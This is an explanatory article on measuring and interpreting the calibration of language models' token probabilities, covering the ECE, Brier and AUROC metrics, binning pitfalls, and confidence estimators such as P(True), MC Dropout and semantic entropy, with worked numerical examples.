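# Calibration of token probabilities in base and post-trained language models

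## Token probabilities, calibration and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), given the preceding text. Chat assistants and coding agents generate their output by picking tokens from these probabilities, one after another. Because the probabilities are already available for every answer, many systems also use them to estimate the chance that an answer is correct. If a model gives the letter "B" a probability of 0.9 on a multiple-choice question, these systems treat B as having a 90% chance of being correct.

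Calibration is the agreement between this kind of confidence and the rate of correct answers. A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7, 90% of those it gives with confidence 0.9, and so on. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, trace it to a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, which grouped days by the forecast chance of rain (10–20%, for example) and showed how often it rained in each group. Machine learning researchers adopted this kind of table to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a small, older image classifier had an average confidence close to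 its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate one was badly overconfident.

Language model developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose probabilities anyone can read.

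### Logits, softmax and temperature

For each token in its vocabulary a model computes a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Take the question "Which planet has the shortest year?" with four lettered options, and suppose that every token other than the four letters has a negligible score.

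| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Venus | 2 | 0.018 | 0.110 | 0.203 |
| B. Mercury | 4 | 0.977 | 0.810 | 0.551 |
| C. Earth | 1 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.123 |
| D. Mars | 1 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.123 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. B's logit is two higher than A's, so at temperature 1 B gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times A's probability. Raising the temperature shrinks the differences and flattens the distribution, and lowering it does the opposite. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's best answer is Mercury in all three columns, but its confidence ranges from 0.55 to 0.98. Which of these confidences is right depends on how often the model is correct when it produces them, and the softmax doesn't determine that.

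Most users know temperature as a setting that controls how varied generated text is. One can also fit its value to labelled answers to correct the model's confidence (see "Correcting the probabilities with labelled examples").

Many tasks fit the same lettered format. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to put the question and all candidate answers in the prompt, assign each candidate a letter, and compute the letters' probabilities from the logits at the position where the answer should appear.

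### Base models and post-trained models

Training has two stages, which affect the token probabilities differently. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large text collection. Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The result is called a base model.

Expected log loss is lowest if and only if a model recovers the true conditional distribution, a standard result noted by Guo and colleagues. Suppose that one word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and another follows it the other 30%. A model that gives the first word probability $q$ and the second $1-q$ has an expected loss of $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. This is 0.93 at $q = 0.95$, 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, and 0.61 at $q = 0.7$, which is the minimum. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) build on this result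 in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model were 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, a simple downward adjustment to its confidence would reduce its loss, and they argue that pretraining should already make such easy improvements.

The training loss pushes a model's probabilities to match the frequency of words in text, and text contains mistakes. If most writers get a fact wrong, a base model that fits this text perfectly will assign a high probability to the wrong answer.

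In the second stage, developers train the base model further to produce a post-trained model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pretraining to predict the next token of a document, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's judgements of responses. Other methods use example responses to instructions, pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, or rewards for a correct final answer. Preference and reward training no longer score the model on how well its probabilities match frequencies. Training on example responses still uses a log loss, but on much narrower and more uniform text than pretraining does. The argument for expecting a base model to be calibrated therefore does not carry over to post-trained models, which are the ones most people use.

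### Calibration is separate from accuracy and from ranking

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The probability runs over a whole population of questions, so no single answer is calibrated or miscalibrated, and the same model can be calibrated on one set of questions and far off on another.

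Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, can improve while calibration gets worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 63% of the questions correctly, and the post-trained version, in its chat format, answered 69% correctly, but calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.17.

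A third property is ranking, which is whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set of half dogs and half cats. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling dogs from cats. Conversely, a model that gives 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones ranks them perfectly but is miscalibrated, because none of the answers given 0.98 are right.

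The traditional way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against average confidence for groups of answers with similar confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) includes an early example for language models, based on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4's average confidence was 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a few questions. A histogram of the confidences below the diagram shows these counts.

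### Three metrics and 100 answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

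$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence $c^+$ than the confidence $c^-$ of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 45 right out of 60 answered with confidence 0.95, 18 out of 30 with confidence 0.75, and 5 out of 10 with confidence 0.55, so its overall accuracy is 68%.

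The accuracies of the three groups are 75%, 60% and 50%, so the gaps are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.17. For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.95 adds 0.05² and each wrong one adds 0.95², and the other groups are scored the same way. The total is 24.05, of which the 15 wrong answers at 0.95 contribute 13.5. Dividing the total by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.2405.

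AUROC compares each of the 68 right answers with each of the 32 wrong ones, which makes 2,176 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 855 pairs, and the two tie in 916. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (855 + 458) / 2,176, or about 0.60, a little better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

The table compares three ways of assigning confidence to this model's answers: using the model's own confidences, assigning 0.68 to every answer, and assigning each group of answers its actual accuracy.

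| Confidence given to the three groups | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.2405 | 0.760 | 0.60 |
| 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 | 0 | 0.2176 | 0.627 | 0.50 |
| 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 | 0 | 0.2095 | 0.609 | 0.60 |

The constant 0.68 has a better ECE and Brier score than the first version, but it doesn't help someone decide which answers to check. Its ECE equals that of the third version, which also keeps the ranking. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so it is the same for the first and third versions, although 0.95 is seriously misleading for answers that are right three times out of four. Which of these faults matters more depends on the use (see "What overconfident probabilities do to abstention and routing").

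The Brier score separates all three rows because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. Kumar and colleagues note that it is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term, which they call sharpness. In the example, the first term is 0.031 and the second is 0.2095. Correcting the three confidences removes the first term but leaves the second, which only a better separation of right from wrong answers can reduce. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, and differs mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.999 has a log loss of 6.9, whereas the Brier score for a single answer is never more than 1.

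But a Brier score is hard to interpret on its own because it combines how well the model ranks its answers, how well it is calibrated and how hard the questions are. A model can get a good Brier score because the benchmark is easy. ECE has a similar weakness. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low error. For example, a model that answers 95% of a benchmark correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.97 has an ECE of 0.02. Strong models now reach that accuracy on many older tests, so a low ECE on those tests means little. Accuracy, a calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC belong together in a report, along with the reliability diagram.

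### Measuring it, and what goes wrong

To measure calibration, evaluators collect questions with known answers that resemble those the model will meet in use, and keep them separate from any tuning data. For each answer, they record the model's confidence and whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that most benchmarks already supply both. Evaluators then draw the reliability diagram, compute the metrics, and put an interval around each metric. The procedure is short, but its details cause problems, most of which concern ECE.

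#### Bins

Binning can make the measured calibration error too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose half the answers in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 have confidence 0.92 and are all right, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 90% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE, although confidence is off by 0.08 in each half. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. In their test on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins for a classifier they had already recalibrated. With finer bins, they found that the error was at least twice that.

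Binning hides calibration error when overconfident and underconfident answers share a bin. In the 100-answer example, all three groups are overconfident, so a single bin would still give an ECE of 0.17. *V-ECE* (2026) proves a related result for an estimator without bins. When calibration error is measured as the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, the estimate is unbiased as long as it correctly places the true accuracy above or below each confidence.

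Using more bins does not solve this, because ECE is biased upward when bins contain few answers. Accuracy within a bin fluctuates by chance, and because ECE uses absolute values, fluctuations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. In a bin of 20 answers with a true accuracy of 0.7, the measured accuracy will differ from 0.7 by about 0.08 on average. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an ECE of around 0.08 on 200 answers split into ten such bins, and about 0.026 on 2,000 answers split into ten bins.

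*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) studied this upward bias by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error could be computed. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to show that a correction has worked. In the simulations, miscalibration could be reliably detected with fewer than 500 answers only if it exceeded 10 percentage points, and detecting a miscalibration of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. Claims about single exam subjects with a few hundred questions each therefore warrant caution. The bias can also lead to the wrong choice of correction method. Standard ECE picked the best of three methods for only 3 of 10 image classifiers, as judged by an error estimate from fitted curves.

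Measured ECE also depends on bin width. Equal-width bins suit confidences that spread over the whole scale, but language models' confidences often don't. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) shows an extreme case with verbalised confidence, the figure a model states in its text. GPT-5.2's stated confidences on MMLU clustered on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, and its ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. Token probabilities that cluster near 1 can cause the same problem.

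Roelofs and colleagues found that every binned estimator they tried was less biased when bins held equal numbers of answers than when they had equal widths. Their own method, ECE-sweep, keeps adding equal-count bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Using it, they selected the best correction for 7 of the 10 classifiers. For models already close to calibrated, they found that an older estimator, which subtracts the expected noise from each bin, was less biased than ECE-sweep. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for language models.

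#### Intervals

Researchers usually use the bootstrap to put an interval around a calibration error. They draw a new sample of the same size from the answers, with replacement, and recompute the metric. They repeat this about 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models on the same questions, they resample the questions and compute the difference in ECE each time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use this method to compare pairs of prompts.

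An interval of this kind measures scatter but not bias. If ECE is too high because the bins hold too few answers, it will be too high in the resamples too. In the example, the gap of 0.20 in the group of 60 answers is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.05 in the group of 10 is a third of a standard error, which chance could easily produce.

#### Smooth ECE

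ECE also has a defect that more data cannot remove: a tiny change in a model's confidence can change its ECE greatly. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to every answer and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence rises to 0.501 on each right answer and falls to 0.499 on each wrong one, ECE computed without bins jumps to 0.499, because every answer at 0.501 is right and every answer at 0.499 is wrong. With bins, whether the jump appears depends on where the bin edges fall.

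Błasiok and Nakkiran's answer is smooth ECE. It replaces the bins with a moving weighted average of the residuals $y_i - p_i$:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

$K_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weight of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that answers near the ends of the scale keep their full weight. A wider bell gives a smaller error, and the method uses the width that equals the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to choose one. If smooth ECE is 0.05, some random adjustment could make the confidences perfectly calibrated while moving them by no more than 0.05 on average. The accompanying software package, relplot, computes smooth ECE, draws the matching diagram and adds bootstrap intervals. Nakkiran and colleagues use smooth ECE throughout their tests of language models.

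*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different metric that is also called smooth ECE, with a fixed width of 0.01, and a third called smooth calibration error. When only a binned ECE is available, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) advises adding the bin width to it. With ten equal-width bins, an ECE of 0.17 becomes 0.27, a cautious figure that shows how little a coarse ECE can guarantee.

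#### The answer key

All these metrics rely on the benchmark's answer key, which can contain errors. If a calibrated model is right on 98% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.98, but a random 5% of the key's entries are wrong, the model will match the key only about 93% of the time and look overconfident by five points. At confidence 0.55, the same error rate makes a difference of only two points. The distortion is largest at high confidence, where a strong model places most of its answers, and adding more questions will not reduce it. When a model looks slightly overconfident near the top of the scale, it is worth checking by hand a few dozen of the confident answers that the key marks wrong.

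#### Top answer or every option

A four-option question yields four probabilities, and there are two ways to score them. Most studies use only the top answer and measure how often it is right. The alternative is to treat each option as a separate prediction, so that 100 questions give 400 predictions. Kumar and colleagues support scoring every option with a medical example. If a patient probably has a benign tumour but is given a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, that 10% also needs to be accurate.

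The two ways give different ECEs for the same model. In the 100-answer example, suppose every question has four options and the model spreads its leftover probability evenly over the three it did not choose. The top answers' probabilities are too high by 0.17 on average, so those of the other three options are too low by the same amount in total. Over all 400 predictions, the average gap, and so the ECE, is (0.17 + 0.17) / 4 = 0.085, half the top-answer figure. It would be lower still with more options.

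Published work mixes the conventions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, plot all options in their calibration charts but compute ECE from the top answer only, so the ECE does not summarise the curve shown with it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE over all four options, but their results do not fit that description well. They report a Brier score of 0.416 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B at 58% accuracy, whereas an average over four options whose probabilities sum to one cannot exceed about 0.32 at that accuracy. Their figures look more like top-answer scores. This uncertainty about the convention affects comparisons with another paper's ECE, but not comparisons within their table, such as base against post-trained Llama.

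## Which probability to read as the model's confidence

Calibration metrics need one confidence per answer, but a 200-token response has 200 probabilities, and there are several ways to get one number from them. These numbers measure different things, such as the chance that the model picks a certain letter, writes a certain string, or labels its own answer true. None of them is defined as the chance that the answer is correct. Some need no further model runs after the response, while others need a second pass through the model or ten more responses.

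### Option letters

For lettered questions, the cheapest confidence is the letter's probability at the answer position, divided by the total for all the letters:

$$c_i = \frac{P(\ell_i \mid x)}{\sum_j P(\ell_j \mid x)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the letter of option $i$ and $x$ is the prompt. This needs one pass and no generated text. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the prompt lists the options before the model answers. Otherwise the model divides its probability among different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

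Letter probabilities show a preference among the listed options, so they only make sense as a confidence if one of those options is right. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help. A system whose candidate answers may all be wrong, for example because they come from a search, shouldn't rely on letter probabilities alone.

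#### When the first token is not the answer

After "Answer:", a base model usually continues with a letter. A post-trained model may start with "Sure" or "I", or decline to answer. Suppose it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, B 0.06, A 0.02, and C and D 0.01 each. The formula above gives a confidence of 0.6 in B, but it uses only a tenth of the total probability, and a reply that starts with "Sure" may give a different answer.

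For six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written reply. On MMLU the two disagreed for 51% of questions with Llama 2 7B, 13% with Llama 2 70B and 9% with Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 2 7B scored 35% when graded by the first token and 41% when graded by the written reply. Mixtral's two scores were almost equal, so comparing them would not reveal that the confidence read from the first token belonged to a different option in 9% of its replies.

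Refusals caused part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but its letter probabilities favoured an answer each time. Stricter formatting instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models on a set of opinion questions, but adding a sample question to the prompt usually made it worse. When the sample ended with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token probabilities favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without a sample.

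These models are old, and the larger ones did better, so the rates will differ for current models, but the cause remains whenever a model writes something before its answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token choices when the prompt changed, except for a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its text.

One remedy, proposed in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), is to write the start of the model's reply, up to a point where only an option letter fits. In the paper's example of an unconstrained reply, "A possible answer could be C", the first token could be mistaken for a choice of option A. Adding up the letters' probabilities before normalising them is a useful check. If the total is far below 1, the model was probably about to write something else.

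### Answers in words

Without letters, the obvious candidate is the probability of the answer's text. For an answer $y$ made of $n$ tokens, this is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The probability of an answer string measures how likely the model is to write exactly those words. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The model has a 90% chance of giving the right answer, but the string "Paris" has a probability of only 0.5. If the model is right on 90% of such questions, the string's probability will look underconfident by 40 percentage points. Normalising over "Paris" and "London" raises it to 0.83, which is still too low.

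Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and showed that it can also change which answer gets the highest probability. One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". A model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little of what remains, so a common but wrong option can get a higher probability.

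*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as

$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \bigl( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \bigr)$$

where $\ell$ runs over the listed answers and $G_\ell$ is the set of all strings that mean the same as $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself. The competition cannot change the model's choice if the probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two best listed answers. In the Paris example both are 0.4, so London could at most draw level even if every unlisted string meant London. Confidence has no such protection, because every bit of probability that goes to another wording of the right answer makes the string's probability too low.

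Holtzman and colleagues' correction divides the answer's probability by its probability after a neutral stem:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For the prompt "The bar closed because", the stem $x_{\text{domain}}$ is "because". A rare phrase has a low probability after both the prompt and the stem, so its rarity largely cancels out in the ratio. Choosing answers by this ratio raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33% to 58%, but lowered it on the easier part of ARC, another science set, from 74% to 63%. The ratio can exceed 1, so it can rank answers but can't serve as a confidence without further fitting.

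### Long responses

Many responses contain reasoning or explanation as well as an answer. To get a confidence from the token probabilities $p_i$, one has to decide which set of tokens $S$ to include and how to combine them. The product is a poor choice for long responses because it shrinks with every token. At 0.95 per token, a response of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.36, and one of 200 tokens about 0.00004. The usual alternatives are the geometric mean, which is the product normalised for length, and the arithmetic mean:

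$$c_{\text{geo}} = \Bigl(\prod_{i \in S} p_i\Bigr)^{1/|S|} \qquad c_{\text{arith}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_i$$

The arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities are both 0.95 for each response, but they differ when a few tokens are unlikely. If nine tokens have probability 0.99 and one has 0.05, the arithmetic mean is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.73.

There is no strong theoretical reason to treat either mean as a confidence. An unusual but harmless word lowers the mean as much as a doubtful number does, and a long run of predictable phrases raises it. Kuhn and colleagues point out that normalising for length assumes that longer responses are no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests, normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, where reference answers vary in length, but none on TriviaQA, where nearly all are very short.

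If a model reasons before answering, the probabilities of its final answer tokens depend on that reasoning, so reading only those tokens to avoid irrelevant words can overstate the model's confidence. After writing "8 − 7 = 1", the model mostly just copies "1" to the answer line, with a probability close to 1 whether or not subtraction was the right step. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 12 in six attempts out of ten and to 15 in the other four, and that it copies the result with probability 0.99. The probability on the answer line is then 0.99 for whichever answer it reached, although the model reaches 12 only about 60% of the time.

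### P(True) and MC Dropout

Instead of reading the probabilities of the original response, one can ask the model whether it is correct. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the next token:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{“True”} \mid x')}{P(\text{“True”} \mid x') + P(\text{“False”} \mid x')}$$

Here $x'$ is the new prompt. This replaces a free-text answer with a two-option question, so the answer's wording no longer matters, but the model has to process the question and response again. It also has to judge its own answers, which Kadavath and colleagues found harder for a model to classify than those of smaller models. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ranking of answers. Showing the model five of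 its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped more with short answers than with code and multi-step mathematics.

MC Dropout needs more computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. Keeping it on after training makes each pass slightly different, and disagreement between passes can indicate uncertainty. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, hold the response fixed, run it through the model $T$ times, and compare the distributions at each answer token:

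$$\mathrm{BALD} = H(\bar{P}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, $P_t$ is the distribution in pass $t$, and $\bar{P}$ is the average over all passes. The confidence is 1 minus BALD, cut off at 0 and then averaged over the answer tokens. BALD measures only how much the passes differ, so the confidence can be high even when every pass is uncertain. If one pass gives two candidate tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, BALD is 0.37 and the confidence is 0.63. If both passes give 0.5 and 0.5, BALD is 0 and the confidence is 1.

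### How the estimators compare on mathematics

Ma and colleagues tested these estimators on five open-weight post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K (1,319 test problems), the harder GSMHard (400) and SVAMP (300). Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a final number, and the researchers computed ECE with ten bins. The table gives the results for two of the models on two of the sets.

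| | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | Qwen3 8B, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.824 | 0.350 | 0.958 | 0.810 |
| ECE of answer tokens, arithmetic mean | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
| ECE of answer tokens, geometric mean | 0.165 | 0.615 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
| ECE of whole response, arithmetic mean | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.006 | 0.144 |
| ECE of whole response, geometric mean | 0.117 | 0.320 | 0.018 | 0.128 |
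| ECE of P(True) | 0.097 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| ECE of P(True), in place | 0.030 | 0.465 | 0.027 | 0.168 |
| ECE of MC Dropout | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.028 |

In the Qwen columns, the answer-token probabilities are saturated near 1. Their ECE equals the error rate, 0.042 on GSM8K and 0.190 on GSMHard, as it would if every answer had a confidence of 1.

Ma and colleagues report that whole-response estimators had lower ECE than answer-only ones for every pair of model and dataset. This holds in all 15 pairs for the whole-response arithmetic mean, but the whole-response geometric mean had slightly higher ECE than an answer-only estimator in two pairs, both on SVAMP (0.170 against 0.169, and 0.033 against 0.028). Some of the bootstrap intervals also overlap. The geometric mean had lower ECE than the arithmetic mean in 11 pairs, including all five on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues attribute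 this to the geometric mean's sensitivity to occasional unlikely steps, which can indicate an error.

When Llama 3.1 8B worked through GSM8K problems, its average token probability started out similar in responses that ended in right answers and those that ended in wrong ones. The averages then diverged as small differences accumulated.

Part of the advantage is luck, though. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the arithmetic mean's average confidence must be within 0.053 of the accuracy, so between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, it was about 0.81 if the model was overconfident throughout. Confidence hardly changed while accuracy fell from 82% to 35%, so much of the reason for the good ECE on GSM8K is that typical token probabilities happen to be close to the model's accuracy there.

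The study doesn't report AUROC, but its Brier scores show that the arithmetic mean separates right from wrong answers only slightly for Llama on GSM8K. The arithmetic mean scored 0.131, whereas giving every answer a confidence of 0.824 would score 0.145.

MC Dropout does less well on the same check. On GSMHard, it had the lowest ECE of any estimator in the main comparison for all five models, but for four of them its Brier score was worse than that of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy (0.252 against 0.228 for Llama 3.1 8B). Its confidences were about right on average but did little to identify the wrong answers.

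The level also depended on the dropout rate, which Ma and colleagues tuned for each pair using 100 labelled examples, an advantage the other estimators did not have. On the tuning examples from GSM8K, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased Llama's ECE from 0.16 to 0.51. The method also needs about five passes and access to the model's weights.

The in-place version of P(True) adds the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, so the model doesn't have to process everything again. This cut the number of tokens processed by 88% on average. Its ECE was equal to or lower than the standard version's in 10 of the 15 pairs. On GSMHard, its ECE was much higher for both Llama models, at 0.47 against 0.33 for the 8B model and 0.48 against 0.25 for the 3B model.

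All of this evidence comes from small models tested on problems with a single numerical answer. A program extracted the answers by looking for a fixed marker, and Ma and colleagues suspect that a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy because it was trained to use a different format. Some of its apparent overconfidence may therefore be due to formatting. A correction fitted on labelled examples can remove most of the gap between estimators (see "Correcting the probabilities with labelled examples"), but one fitted on one dataset may fail on another (see "How miscalibration changes with subject, difficulty and language").

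### Semantic confidence and semantic entropy

The most direct way to deal with different wordings and lines of reasoning is to sample several complete responses and count how many give the same answer. Semantic confidence is the share of the most common one:

$$c_{\text{sem}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{response } m \text{ gives answer } a\bigr]$$

Semantic confidence estimates how often the model gives a particular answer, whatever the wording or the reasoning before it. With enough samples, it comes to 0.9 in the Paris example and 0.6 in the example with 12 and 15. Nakkiran and colleagues sample at temperature 1 so that the share of samples giving each answer reflects the model's own distribution. They found semantic confidence reliably calibrated only for base models answering in a word or a sentence, not for post-trained models or chain-of-thought responses.

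Sampling requires $M$ full generations for each question, and a small $M$ makes the estimate noisy. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share has a standard error of 0.14 with ten samples and 0.05 with 100. Using the largest share as the confidence also inflates it when several answers are about equally likely.

The responses also have to be grouped by meaning, which is easy when they are numbers. For text, Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each response to a short standard answer. Kuhn and colleagues use a small classifier to test whether each of two responses implies the other. On 300 hand-labelled responses, the classifier was right 93% of the time for TriviaQA and 96% for CoQA. Confidence comes out too low if the grouping separates paraphrases and too high if it merges different answers.

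Kuhn and colleagues summarise the groups with semantic entropy:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{a} P(a \mid x)\,\ln P(a \mid x)$$

The sum runs over meanings, and $P(a \mid x)$ adds up the probabilities of all responses with meaning $a$. In the Paris example, ordinary entropy over the three strings is 0.94, while semantic entropy is 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is. Semantic entropy takes every meaning into account, not just the most common one, but it has no fixed upper limit and isn't a probability. It can rank answers, but calibrating it requires fitting a map from entropy to accuracy.

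Semantic entropy worked well as a ranking in Kuhn and colleagues' tests with OPT, a family of base models from 2022. With ten samples per question from the largest model, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct answers gave 0.79 and 0.66. P(True) did far worse than semantic entropy, but the OPT models were smaller than Kadavath and colleagues' largest model and had fewer examples in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about P(True) in stronger models.

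Sampling cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore claim to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary and so vary from sample to sample. If a model has learned a false date and repeats it in all ten samples, its semantic confidence is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0.

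### Which commercial models return token probabilities

All these estimators are available for an open-weight model, but for a commercial model the choice depends on the API (the interface through which programs call the model). APIs return log probabilities, so a returned value of −0.105 means a probability of $e^{-0.105}$, or 0.90.

OpenAI's chat completions interface can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but possibly not for every model. Its reference page, *Create chat completion*, says that parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. A developer should send a test request to the exact model before designing a system around its probabilities.

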